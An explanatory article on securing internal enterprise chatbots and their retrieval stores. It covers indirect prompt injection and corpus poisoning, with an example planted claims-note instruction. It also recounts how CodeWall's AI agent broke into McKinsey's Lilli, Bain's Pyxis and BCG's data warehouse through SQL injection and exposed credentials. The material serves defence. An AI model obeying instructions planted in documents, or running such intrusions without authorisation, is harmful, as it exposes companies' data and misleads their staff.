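# Security of internal enterprise chatbots and their retrieval stores: system prompts, knowledge corpora and write access

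## What does an internal AI assistant store, and who can read or change it?

An internal assistant is a chatbot that a company runs for its own staff and connects to its own documents and systems. Employees ask it about travel rules, past projects or the state of a customer's claim, and it answers in prose, often with links to its sources. A large language model writes the answers. The model usually comes from an outside developer whose training data did not include the company's files, so the assistant has to look up company information.

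Internal assistants usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document store for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to Facebook's AI research team in 2020. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) reports that nearly every enterprise deployment now uses RAG because it bases answers on documents and can draw on information newer than the model's training.

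Besides the model, a company that runs an internal AI assistant has to protect standing instructions, copies of documents, a numerical index of those copies, permission records, transcripts and passwords. Several of these supply text to the model, so whoever changes them can change the answers. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 135 studies, puts at the centre of the problem an attacker's ability to steer the output without altering the model or the prompt that the user sees.

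### From question to answer

Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of an officer at an insurer who asks whether a certain policy covers water damage from a burst geyser (a water heater) and what the status of claim 4471 is.

When the officer logs in, the company's identity system confirms who she is and passes her user name and groups to the assistant. The assistant can then search with that identity, or it can drop it and use a single service account that has access to everything.

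An embedding model then converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that similar texts lie close together. The vector store is the database that holds such lists for every stored passage, usually with the passages themselves. The search compares the question's list with the stored ones, most often by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

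cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's vector, d is the vector of a stored passage (a chunk), q · d is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and |q| and |d| are the vectors' lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at a right angle. If every vector has length 1, the denominator is 1 and the formula reduces to q · d.

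Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the question be (1, 0), and let the store hold three chunks:

- A = (0.8, 0.6) scores 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8
- B = (0.6, 0.8) scores 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6
- C = (0, 1) scores 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0

Top-k retrieval returns the k chunks with the highest scores, so k = 2 returns A and B. Mu and colleagues list Euclidean distance and the dot product as alternatives to cosine similarity. For vectors of length 1, all three rank the chunks in the same order, because the dot product equals the cosine and the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine (0.4, 0.8 and 2 in the example).

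The ranking has no minimum score. If someone deleted A, the search would return B and C, although C has nothing to do with the question. A chunk's rank also depends on the other chunks in the store. A new chunk D at (0.96, 0.28) would score 0.96, take first place and push B out of the results, even though B had not changed. Corpus poisoning, the planting or altering of documents so that the assistant gives the answers an attacker wants, relies on this method of ranking. The score does not account for who wrote D, whether D is true, or whether the officer may read it.

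Permission-aware retrieval addresses that last gap by returning only chunks that the asking user is allowed to read. The officer, for example, is allowed to read claim 4471, which is in her queue, but not claim 4472. If both claims concern burst geysers, the notes on them will have similar embeddings and similar scores, so a search without permission checks could return both. Permission-aware retrieval works only if somebody has stored the permissions where the search can apply them.

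Many systems then run a reranker, a second model that compares the question with the candidates more closely and reorders them. Next, the application assembles the prompt from the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, sent with every request), the retrieved chunks, the earlier turns of the conversation and the new question. The model continues this text with an answer, the application displays it, and the officer writes "not covered" on the file.

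Darapaneni and colleagues count five places that may hold the exchange by the end of the day: the open session, the conversation history, a technical trace of the request, a cache, and the model's parameters if the company trains the model further on its conversations. The cache, which is easy to overlook, saves money by storing answers and reusing them when someone else asks nearly the same thing. If a stored answer mentions claim 4471 and the next person has no right to see that claim, the assistant discloses it without running a search.

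### From document to index

The knowledge corpus is the set of documents the assistant retrieves from. These documents come from shared drives, wikis, mailboxes and ticket systems. A connector, a program with its own login to one of those systems, copies the documents at intervals. Extraction software then pulls out the text, sometimes including text that a human reader wouldn't notice, such as white letters on a white page.

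Next, the software cuts the text into chunks. Chunk size is a compromise because, as Mu and colleagues note, large chunks blur a passage's central point and small ones fragment its meaning. An embedding model then computes a vector for each chunk. The same model, or one built to match it, must also process the questions, or the distances between question and chunk vectors would be meaningless. Finally, the index stores each chunk's vector, text and metadata together. The metadata should include the access-control list (ACL), which records which users or groups may open the source document.

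The company now has a second copy of its documents, outside the system that enforced the original permissions. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that vector databases arrived without the access controls that relational databases had developed over forty years, and that early releases of several had no authentication. The ACL in the index is also a copy, so when a manager withdraws someone's access to a folder, the index applies the old entry until the next synchronisation. Deletion is also incomplete until it reaches the document, its chunks, their vectors and any cached answer that drew on them.

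Copying text into the corpus also increases the number of people who can add to it. A write path is any route, permitted or not, by which text enters a store that the model later reads. The ordinary write path into the corpus runs through the connector, so anyone who can save something in a location the connector reads from can add text to the corpus. Darapaneni and colleagues name an insider, an attacker with access to a shared drive, and a customer who files a support ticket as people who could do this. The customer can do so without an account at the company.

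### The stores, side by side

Job titles and products differ between companies, but access in a typical deployment looks like this:

| Store | Normal readers | Normal writers | After an unauthorised read | After an unauthorised write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | The model, at every request; developers | Developers and administrators | The attacker learns rules, filters and role names, plus any password left in the text | Answers change for every user, from the next request on |
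| Document chunks | The model, for a user with rights to the source; index administrators | The ingestion software, hence anyone who can edit a source | Company documents leak as plain text | False statements or hidden instructions reach people who ask on that subject |
| Vectors | The search software | The embedding software | The attacker can reconstruct much of the text | Chunks surface for the wrong questions or disappear from the right ones |
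| ACL metadata | The retrieval filter | The synchronisation software; administrators | The attacker learns who works on what and where the restricted files are | Restricted documents open to the wrong people, or vanish for the right ones |
| Conversation logs | Each employee, for their own; auditors and some engineers | The application, automatically | Questions, pasted material and quoted documents leak | Investigators work from a false record; reloaded history misleads the model |
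| Long-term memory | The model, in later sessions; the employee concerned | The assistant, from conversations; the employee | Personal facts and working habits leak | A false fact or an instruction returns in session after session |
| Connector credentials | The connectors; administrators | Administrators | The attacker enters the source systems directly, with the connector's rights | The connector fails, or imports from a source that the attacker controls |

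An unauthorised read exposes what a store holds at that moment, while an unauthorised write affects everyone who uses the store until someone notices and repairs it. Connector credentials are the exception, because an attacker who reads them can sometimes use them to write elsewhere. The table lists the stores in separate rows, but an operator may keep several in one database. A single break-in at Lilli, the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey, reached more than one store.

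System prompts are part of a wider prompt layer, which is all the stored instructions and settings that steer the model, including routing rules and retrieval settings. Even a small change to a setting can affect answers. In the earlier example, lowering k from 2 to 1 removes chunk B from every answer of that kind and leaves no sign of tampering in any document.

Security teams commonly describe these weaknesses using terms from OWASP, an open community that publishes ranked lists of software risks. Two entries in its 2025 list for language-model applications match rows of the table. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* holds that a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control. According to that entry, leaked wording is a minor problem, and the serious faults are putting a password in the prompt or letting the model decide who may do what. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*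 covers unauthorised access to embeddings, leaks between user groups that share a database, reconstruction of text from vectors (embedding inversion) and poisoned data.

The numbering changed in the new edition that OWASP (2026) published on 3 August 2026. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, the entry on system prompts became LLM08:2026, Hidden Context Exposure, and now also covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and anything else in the prompt that the user does not see. Vector and embedding weaknesses moved to LLM09:2026 with the same scope. "LLM08" therefore refers to different entries in the old and new editions.

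Prompt injection, in which text entering the prompt makes the model depart from its instructions, ranks first on both lists. That ranking rests mostly on expert opinion. Invicti reports that a community vote carried three quarters of the weight and a set of 7,714 recorded incidents the rest, and that prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten on the incidents alone. OWASP says this is because defenders work hard on it, so fewer clean attacks reach the public record. That may be right, but the incidents came from public vulnerability databases, which are a poor source of evidence on failures inside companies' private assistants.

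### Why stored text can act as a command

Older software had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, a visitor types part of a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Developers fixed this with parameterised queries, which set the command's structure first and then put the visitor's text into a slot that the database never treats as a command. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, place prompt injection in a series with SQL injection, buffer overflows and cross-site scripting. Structural changes solved or contained the older problems where attempts to recognise hostile input had not. They list the fix for prompt injection as "open".

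The fix for SQL injection does not carry over to prompt injection because it relies on SQL's grammar, which lets a parser tell a command from the data inserted into it. Natural language has no such marker, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model only predicts the next token and has no internal distinction between data and instructions. The system prompt, question, retrieved chunks and conversation history reach the model as a single sequence. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes how the same layers process all of it.

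Developers wrap retrieved text in tags, give each speaker a role and add warnings about untrusted content. David C agrees that this labelling makes attacks harder, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says it is not a hard security boundary. One reason is that models infer who is speaking more from how a text sounds than from its label, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026).

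*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that map instructions and data into the same vector space without enforced separation, as today's usual designs do. How often an attack works varies with the model and the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. In tests on coding agents, hidden instructions succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

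A sentence in a document stored for an internal assistant can therefore work as an instruction. Suppose a claims note contains a line telling the assistant to ignore the policy wording and report the damage as covered. The officer never opens the note, but her question retrieves it. The line then enters the prompt next to the operator's own instructions, and the model may obey it. This is called indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads. The attack succeeds only if the search returns the chunk containing the line and the model acts on it.

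Hostile text that a user pastes into a chat normally stops having an effect when the session ends, but hostile text in the corpus or long-term memory can take effect whenever a request retrieves it.

A planted document can also do harm without containing any instruction. If it falsely states that the policy covers burst geysers, even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would repeat the claim, because retrieval is meant to make the model rely on the documents.

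The usual way to assess such risks is to give each input a trust label. Narisetty and colleagues treat the system prompt as trusted, the user's words as trusted with reservations (because people paste in text from elsewhere), and everything else as untrusted, including retrieved documents, email and stored memory. The system prompt can be trusted only as long as no outsider can write to the place where the operator stores it.

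David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of a less privileged party. An internal assistant fits this description well because its connectors often have access to more than any single employee does.

### Who the attackers are

What an attacker can do to these stores depends mostly on where they start.

An anonymous outsider has no account, so the staff login should stop them. To get past it, they need an ordinary technical flaw, such as an interface that skips authentication or a vector store open to the internet. Such a flaw may give them direct access to a database, in which case the model's resistance to manipulation doesn't matter.

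Outsiders who can send mail, submit CVs as job applicants or open tickets as customers have less access but can start an attack more easily. They can't read anything inside the company, but they have a write path if the assistant processes mailboxes or tickets. To steal data, they still need an employee's request to bring their text into the prompt and a channel for exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of the organisation.

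An ordinary employee can log in, ask as many questions as they like and edit some of the sources. They may use the assistant to read material beyond their clearance, or plant a document that serves their interests. They can also cause damage by accident. OWASP's entry on vector weaknesses includes unintentional poisoning, and an outdated price list left in a connected folder can mislead colleagues just as a forged one can.

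A privileged insider is an administrator, developer or data engineer whose normal work tools let them read logs, rewrite the system prompt or edit ACLs. Training the model to resist injection does not stop them, so the company has to rely on a second person's approval for changes and on audit records that the insider cannot alter.

A compromised supplier may be the model's developer, the host of the vector store, the maker of a connector or the operator of the embedding service. Darapaneni and colleagues observe that a shared embedding service receives every question and every document. They add that the customer cannot see the model provider's temporary prompt cache and can rely only on the contract and the provider's attestation.

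Experiments do not cover these five evenly. Narisetty and colleagues set out the threat model now standard in research on prompt injection, in which the attacker controls at least one untrusted channel, knows the system and adapts to its defences, but controls neither the model's weights nor the software that enforces the rules. This fits the sender of a malicious email and mostly fits the ordinary employee. It excludes an administrator who can switch off the enforcement software and a supplier who can alter the model, so the success rates from such experiments do not measure the risk from either.

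## What did the break-in at McKinsey's assistant Lilli show?

On 28 February 2026 a software agent built by CodeWall, a London security start-up, broke into the production database behind Lilli, the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey. The agent began with no account and no inside knowledge. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, it had read and write access to the whole database within two hours. McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and fixed it, but the two companies give different impressions of how serious the break-in was.

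McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023. CodeWall says more than 70% of the firm's roughly 43,000 staff use it, sending over 500,000 prompts a month. In early 2025 Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's chief technology and platform officer, described the design to The Stack, a technology news site. The firm had used OpenAI's embedding models to turn its accumulated knowledge into vectors. Lilli searched by meaning and by keyword, reordered the results with a reranker from Cohere, filtered them for relevance and cited its sources. The agent got in through an ordinary web interface, so it did not need to defeat any of these components.

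### The way in

A web application usually has an application programming interface (API), a set of addresses, called endpoints, to which other programs send requests. When a consultant searches in Lilli, the browser sends a request to an endpoint and a server runs the search. McKinsey had left the documentation for Lilli's API open to the public. It listed more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which did not require a login.

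One of those 22 recorded users' searches in the database. It accepted JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. An invented request might look like this:

`{"query": "burst geyser", "language": "en"}`

To store the search, the server has to write a command in SQL, the language of relational databases. A well-built command has this shape:

`INSERT INTO searches (query, language) VALUES (?, ?)`

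The question marks are placeholders in a parameterised query, the standard defence against SQL injection. Lilli's developers had protected the values this way, but the server also took the field names from the request and pasted them into the text of the command, where "query" and "language" appear above. The database parsed that text as SQL, so anyone who sent a fragment of SQL in place of a field name could change what the command did.

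More parameters would not have closed the gap, because a parameter can hold only a value. A database needs the table and column names before it can check a command or plan how to run it, so the column names must be in the command's text from the start. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, cites OWASP's guidance that table names, column names and sort orders do not get the protection that values get. The usual remedy is for the server to reject any field name that is not on a fixed list of permitted names.

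The agent noticed the flaw because the database's error messages repeated the field names it had sent word for word, a sign that the names had reached the database as part of a command. It then made fifteen more attempts. Each error message revealed a little more of the command's structure, until the database returned live production data. CodeWall calls these attempts "blind", the usual term for an injection in which the attacker cannot see the results of a query directly and has to infer them from errors or delays.

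CodeWall ran ZAP, a widely used free scanner, against the same system, and it did not find the flaw. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had also missed it for more than two years. Lilli had been in production for roughly that long, but neither company has said when the vulnerable endpoint went live, so the flaw may be more recent.

The agent then combined the injection with a second weakness. Suppose the insurance officer's browser requests claim 4471 by its number. If the application checks only that she has logged in, and not that she may see that particular claim, she can change the number to 4472 and read a colleague's case. Security specialists used to call this an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), and OWASP's current term, as D'Angelo explains, is broken object-level authorization (BOLA). CodeWall says its agent used this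 weakness to read the search histories of individual McKinsey employees, which revealed what they were working on. The agent probably used employee identifiers already obtained through the injection to request one person's history after another.

### What the agent could reach

CodeWall published a long list of counts. Most of them measure how much material lay within reach, and they leave a good deal open.

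| Material | CodeWall's figure | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million, in plain text | Whether the agent read messages or counted rows |
| Files | 728,000, including 192,000 PDFs, 93,000 spreadsheets, 93,000 presentations and 58,000 Word documents | Whether the agent could open the files or only see their names and addresses |
| User accounts | 57,000 | Why there were more accounts than employees |
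| Assistants and workspaces | 384,000 and 94,000 | What they contained |
| Document chunks | 3.68 million, with storage paths and metadata | Whether the SQL injection or some other route led to them |
| Prompt and model configurations | 95, across 12 types of model | How many of them were system prompts |
| Material passing through outside AI services | 1.1 million files, 217,000 agent messages and over 266,000 vector stores at OpenAI | Whether the agent could read the contents |

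Rough arithmetic shows that the larger figures are at least possible. Even if Lilli started in January 2023, it had run for at most 38 months by the end of February 2026. At 500,000 prompts a month, that makes 19 million prompts, or 38 million messages if every prompt received one answer. CodeWall's figure of 46.5 million is higher, but 500,000 is a minimum, and many chat systems also store intermediate steps as messages. The number of chunks is also plausible. McKinsey has said the knowledge corpus contains more than 200,000 documents, and CodeWall has said more than 100,000. That gives roughly 18 to 37 chunks per document, which would be normal for consulting reports.

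It is least clear whether the agent obtained the files themselves or only their names. CodeWall says the names alone were sensitive and mentions a direct download address "for anyone who knew where to look". According to FStech's *McKinsey working to fix flaws in AI system after hack*, which draws on a Financial Times report, the agent obtained the names of the documents. A file name can disclose a client or a planned merger, but a list of names is a much smaller loss than the documents. McKinsey did not say in its public statement where it kept the files.

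It is also unclear whether the chunks were in the database. CodeWall lists them among the things its agent found beyond it, in McKinsey's wider systems. The same list includes the prompt configurations, but CodeWall says a few paragraphs later that the system prompts were in the same database as the messages. By CodeWall's account, then, the same injection clearly gave access to both the prompts and the conversations, but the chunks may have been stored elsewhere.

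CodeWall's most serious claim is that an attacker could have rewritten Lilli's system prompts with one SQL command inside one web request, and that the new instructions would have taken effect without a software release. It does not report having altered a prompt, and it describes all its testing as "verification-only". An attacker can turn an injection in a command that stores searches into a separate command that edits prompts only if the database, the software that connects to it and the privileges of the account it uses allow this. CodeWall has published none of these details.

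### How far the two accounts conflict

CodeWall emailed McKinsey's security team on 1 March. The next day, by CodeWall's timeline, the firm's chief information security officer replied and asked for evidence, and McKinsey closed the unauthenticated endpoints, took a development environment offline and blocked public access to the API documentation. CodeWall published its post on 9 March.

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) followed on 11 March. The firm said that it had fixed the issue within hours and that an investigation, with help from an outside forensics firm, had found "no evidence" that CodeWall, or anyone else without authorisation, had accessed clients' data or confidential information.

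McKinsey's statement and CodeWall's post about 46.5 million exposed conversations are mostly about different things, though they seem to contradict each other. Kiledjian's *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up* separates what an attacker could have reached, what they actually accessed and what they verifiably took. CodeWall's totals belong in the first category. An agent can get a table's row count from a database without retrieving any rows, so it can count 46.5 million messages without reading any. McKinsey's finding belongs in the second category and covers only client information. Neither company claims that the agent took the database.

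CodeWall says its agent saw real employee identifiers and individual search histories. McKinsey's denial does not cover employee data, the firm's own research or the system prompts, so it is compatible with the agent having accessed all of these. The denial is harder to reconcile with extensive reading of the chats. CodeWall says consultants used Lilli to discuss client engagements, and anyone who read a large sample of those conversations would almost certainly have seen client information. If both companies are right, the agent opened few messages or none.

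A finding of "no evidence" is also only as reliable as the logs it is based on. A firm can rule out a great deal if it records every database query, but very little if it records only logins. McKinsey has not published the forensic findings or said what its logs captured.

CodeWall's version is also open to doubt. The company released no payloads (the exact inputs that trigger the flaw), and Kiledjian points out that it provided no screenshots or file hashes. He also doubts the two-hour figure because blind injection normally extracts data slowly, although detailed error messages would have sped it up. CodeWall has a commercial interest too. Its post ends with an invitation to book a call, and SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* cites the McKinsey case in reporting the company's commercial launch in October.

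McKinsey's confirmation that the vulnerability existed supports CodeWall's account. Price also told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before agreeing on a publication date. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the numbers, but that doesn't mean it vouched for them.

CodeWall's claims lack independent confirmation. The case's entry in the public AI Incident Database, *Incident 1412*, lists only one report, CodeWall's own post. Retellings have tended to state the claims more strongly than CodeWall did. Jon Iwry's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (Wharton, 2026), for example, refers to 728,000 "confidential files" and 95 "writable system prompts", but CodeWall's figure of 95 includes model configurations as well as prompts.

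Kiledjian also questions whether CodeWall had permission. McKinsey has a public policy inviting researchers to report flaws, but he found no confirmation that it covered Lilli's production systems. Price says the policy is explicit authorisation. CodeWall also says that its agent proposed McKinsey as a target by itself, but Price told The Stack that he had asked a model to list high-profile organisations that publish disclosure policies and meet a few other criteria.

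### Ordinary application security, or something new?

D'Angelo, a co-founder of Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, argues that the incident was an application security failure that happened to reach an AI system. Nobody tricked the model, and web developers have known about all of the faults for years: public documentation, missing logins, unsafely constructed SQL and missing checks on individual records.

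On this view, the AI element lies in the consequences. If prompts, routing rules, retrieval settings and user histories share one backend, anyone who can write to it can change how the assistant behaves. Altering a prompt gives the model different instructions, and editing metadata changes which documents the search returns. At the insurer, for example, an intruder could add a group to the ACL entry for claim 4472, and permission-aware retrieval would then return the claim to that group as if a manager had approved it. The model would still be working normally. D'Angelo states this conditionally because outsiders know only what the two companies have disclosed about Lilli's architecture.

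Iwry thinks "data breach" is too narrow a category. He compares a rewritten prompt to a supply-chain compromise, in which an attacker tampers with a component that many people trust. In his comparison, the component is the reasoning behind a firm's advice. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports company Dream11, agreed in The Stack that the individual flaws were classic ones, but said traditional security frameworks have no category for silently changing how an assistant responds to every employee.

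D'Angelo's argument about how to prevent such a break-in is the more convincing one. A login requirement on the vulnerable endpoint would have kept an anonymous agent from exploiting the injection flaw, and a list of permitted field names would have prevented the injection altogether. Training the model to resist manipulation would have done neither. Data can also be silently altered in systems without AI. Someone who can write to an insurer's ordinary database can change a premium or the bank account that a payment goes to.

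Iwry's point matters more after an intrusion. An auditor can check a premium against its correct value, but a small change to a system prompt can bias answers on every subject without producing a figure that fails to add up. CodeWall claims that such a change "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian rejects this as too absolute, because a company that audits its database or keeps versions of its prompts can detect the change if investigators look for it. Iwry recommends that they ask what data left, whether anyone altered the model's behaviour, and whether the firm should recheck earlier answers. McKinsey's statement covers only the data.

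### Bain and BCG

CodeWall next used its agent to target McKinsey's two main rivals, because it expected firms building similar products at a similar speed to make similar mistakes. The agent started on both firms on 12 March.

According to OODA Loop's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey* (2026), part of Bain's private equity practice uses the hacked system, Pyxis, to assess companies before an investment, and Pyxis includes a chatbot for questions about consumer transactions. CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* reports that within 18 minutes the agent found a working username and password in a JavaScript file that the Pyxis website sent to every visitor's browser. Once logged in, the agent found an endpoint that accepted raw SQL and returned results through its error messages. The endpoint's database account could read and write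 across 11 databases.

The material within reach included 9,989 conversations with the chatbot. Some came from employees of Bain's clients, who were asking about competitors, so Pyxis was not purely internal. Any logged-in user could also read its 18,621-character system prompt in the metadata attached to conversations. The activity log was a worse exposure because it held 36,869 login tokens, strings that a server accepts as proof that a user has already signed in. Each was stored next to its owner's email address and was valid for a year, so anyone who read the log could have impersonated those users without a password.

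Bain replaced the exposed password on 18 March, a day after CodeWall's email, and had fixed everything by 19 March. Its public reply is known from summaries of a Financial Times article. AI Directory's *Hacker says it accessed Bain Pyxis AI tool using public code* reports that Bain brought in outside specialists, added protections and disagreed with CodeWall about the nature of the platform and the size of the problem. Rankiteo's *Bain & Company and Boston Consulting Group* (2026) includes Bain's statement that Pyxis runs separately from its core client systems and does not store proprietary data.

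The system at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) was a data warehouse, not a chatbot. In CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse*, the agent again started from public API documentation, which covered 372 endpoints. One endpoint ran any SQL query it received and required no login, so the agent did not need an injection. CodeWall counted 3.17 trillion rows, mostly licensed data on employment, pay and purchases, and says the account running the queries could also alter them.

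BCG fixed the flaw within two days of being notified and declined to comment for CodeWall's post. According to Rankiteo, BCG later described the system as an isolated warehouse of anonymised, public data. CodeWall says it saw the real names of BCG staff, including 399 people matched to the cases they were working on. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and neither side has published anything that would show which is accurate.

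At all three firms, a database ran text from an outsider as a command. At Bain and BCG, according to CodeWall, the account that ran the command had far more privileges than it needed. These cases do not show that such flaws are typical of company assistants, because CodeWall chose the targets and does not report in its posts how often its agent has searched a company and found nothing.

### What cheap automated attack changes

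Price told The Stack that the McKinsey break-in used $20 worth of tokens, the units in which model developers charge for use. That excludes the cost of building the agent and of any failed attempts on other companies. Even so, it shows why the economics of break-ins are shifting. If one company in a hundred has a flaw of this kind and checking each company costs $20, an attacker would pay $2,000 per break-in on average. Using a human specialist who spent five days on each company at $1,000 a day would raise that to $500,000.

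When people had to look for vulnerabilities by hand, an obscure internal tool had some protection because few would spend a week studying it. Conventional scanners were cheap, but they look mainly for known patterns and did not commonly test for injection through field names. An AI agent can read an unexpected error message, guess its cause and try again, which used to take a lot of skilled human labor.

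Criminals have since adopted similar tools. In September 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that no large rise in attacks had followed that summer's warnings about AI. But on 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using agent software originally written for authorised security testing, and they ran it on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. Martin quotes the NCSC publication at length in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

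None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. In the NCSC's assessment, the new element was the software, which works faster than people, searches exhaustively, learns at once from its failures and costs little to run at scale. The agency gave the examples of a forgotten key and an unprotected API, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but can now be found by an attacker in minutes. Bain's exposed password and McKinsey's open endpoints closely resemble these examples.

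The NCSC also reported that established good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and that current tools are noisy and so easy to detect. Detecting them still requires monitoring, and neither company has reported that monitoring caught the agent before CodeWall's email arrived. McKinsey said it learned of the flaw from the researcher. The NCSC expects that future tools could put more weight on stealth, which would make them harder to detect.

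Defenders can run the same kind of agent against their own systems, with the advantage of knowing which endpoints exist, but they may not have long to do it. On 1 December the NCSC warned of a further increase in AI hacking capability after two models solved the hardest hacking exercise that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, one with no deliberately planted flaw. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to install security fixes within hours. An internal assistant is a good place to start reducing exposure, because all its legitimate users are staff and its API seldom needs to be open to anonymous outsiders.

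## Can an employee read documents through the assistant that they are not cleared for?

An employee can read restricted documents through an assistant without breaking into anything. The officer at the insurer asks an ordinary question, the search returns the closest chunks, and one of them comes from a file that nobody meant her to see. This can happen because the assistant failed to apply her permissions, or because it applied them correctly but they were too broad.

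### How restricted text reaches an ordinary user

The connector needs a login that can read everything it copies, and the easiest one to set up can read everything. In SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing company files, the Sites.Read.All permission lets an application read every site in the company. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026), an account by engineers who built such a system for a customer, calls granting it a common mistake. The engineers instead used Sites.Selected, which gives the application no access until an administrator grants it site by site.

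Narrowing the connector's login limits what a thief could do with it, but doesn't restrict which employees can read the files it copies. A connector limited to the human resources site still copies every file on that site. If the assistant then searches the index under its own identity, every employee who asks it a question effectively has the connector's read access to those files.

Permissions can also disappear when the software cuts documents into chunks. A SharePoint file often has no access list of its own because it inherits one from its folder or site, so a program that extracts only the text leaves the permissions behind. The ingestion software has to work out who can open each file and write that list onto every chunk. If a chunk's list is blank, the only safe rule is that nobody may read it.

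A summary should be visible only to people who can read all of its sources. If the assistant writes a briefing from one file open to the claims and legal teams and another open to claims and finance, only the claims team should see the briefing, because only that team can read both files.

The index's copy of each list also goes out of date between synchronisations. If the connector runs once a night, someone who loses access to a folder at nine in the morning can still get its contents from the assistant for the rest of the day. The engineers' customer accepted such a delay. The engineers suggest shortening it by having SharePoint notify the pipeline whenever permissions change.

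Deleted files cause a similar problem. A connector that fetches only files changed since its last run does not detect deletions. Unless the source reports them, or the connector regularly compares the whole index with the source, the assistant keeps using the deleted files' chunks to answer questions.

The last route is overly broad file permissions, which involve no technical fault. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, helps an employee write her first-quarter goals and mentions that her job ends in February, which it found in a restructuring file marked "Don't Share". Copilot returns only material that the user already has permission to view, but that is often far more than anyone intended, because of sites shared with the whole company, public links and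 groups that nobody has reviewed for years. Microsoft lists such oversharing among the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot.

Before assistants, an employee would have had to guess that the restructuring file existed and then hunt for it. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, told John that permission systems relied on that effort to deter curious people, and that agents "don't get frustrated or tired". He also said Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have seen it. He gave no figures, and his company profits from the concern, but the mechanism is plausible because semantic search finds a file by its subject, so the employee does not need to know its name or location.

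The company has to fix oversharing by correcting permissions at the source, because even a better filter would enforce the same wrong permissions. Until then, it can hide sensitive SharePoint sites from Copilot with a setting called Restricted Content Discovery. This makes the files hard to find again, as they were before Copilot, but it adds no protection, because anyone who has a link can still open them.

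### Permission-aware retrieval, step by step

Permission-aware retrieval starts during ingestion, when the software stores the list of permitted users and groups with each chunk. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)* describes what happens when somebody asks a question:

1. The officer signs in, and the company's identity system issues her a login token.
2. The assistant sends the search service her question with two credentials. One shows that the application may use the index, and the other is her token.
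3. The search service reads her user ID from the token and looks up her groups in the company directory.
4. It builds a filter that admits a chunk if the chunk's list contains her ID or any of her groups, and adds this to whatever filters the application has set.
5. It returns the best-matching chunks that pass, and the assistant puts only those in the prompt.

The officer's request for claim 4471 succeeds because her group is on that claim's list. The notes on claim 4472 never reach the model, so it cannot reveal them however she words the question.

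In this design the service looks up the employee's groups when she asks a question, but it reads each document's access list from the index. Removing her from a group takes effect almost at once, apart from any caching, but if the group is removed from a folder, she keeps her access until the next synchronisation. In urgent cases, such as a dismissal, changing group membership or disabling the account is faster than editing folders.

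How a system handles a failed group lookup or a missing user token matters as much as its normal operation. If the group lookup fails, Microsoft's service returns an error instead of a partly filtered result. If the application sends no user token, the service returns only documents open to everyone. Two preview versions from 2025 instead returned every document to an application that had a valid key but sent no user token, so a developer who left out one header could have exposed the whole index without any visible error. Microsoft changed this in November 2025.

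The service supports up to 1,000 permission entries for a SharePoint file and 32 for a file in one of Microsoft's bulk storage systems, and it may not enforce entries beyond those limits. Administrators can also send a header that switches the filter off to investigate faulty results, so the right to use that header is as sensitive as the index itself.

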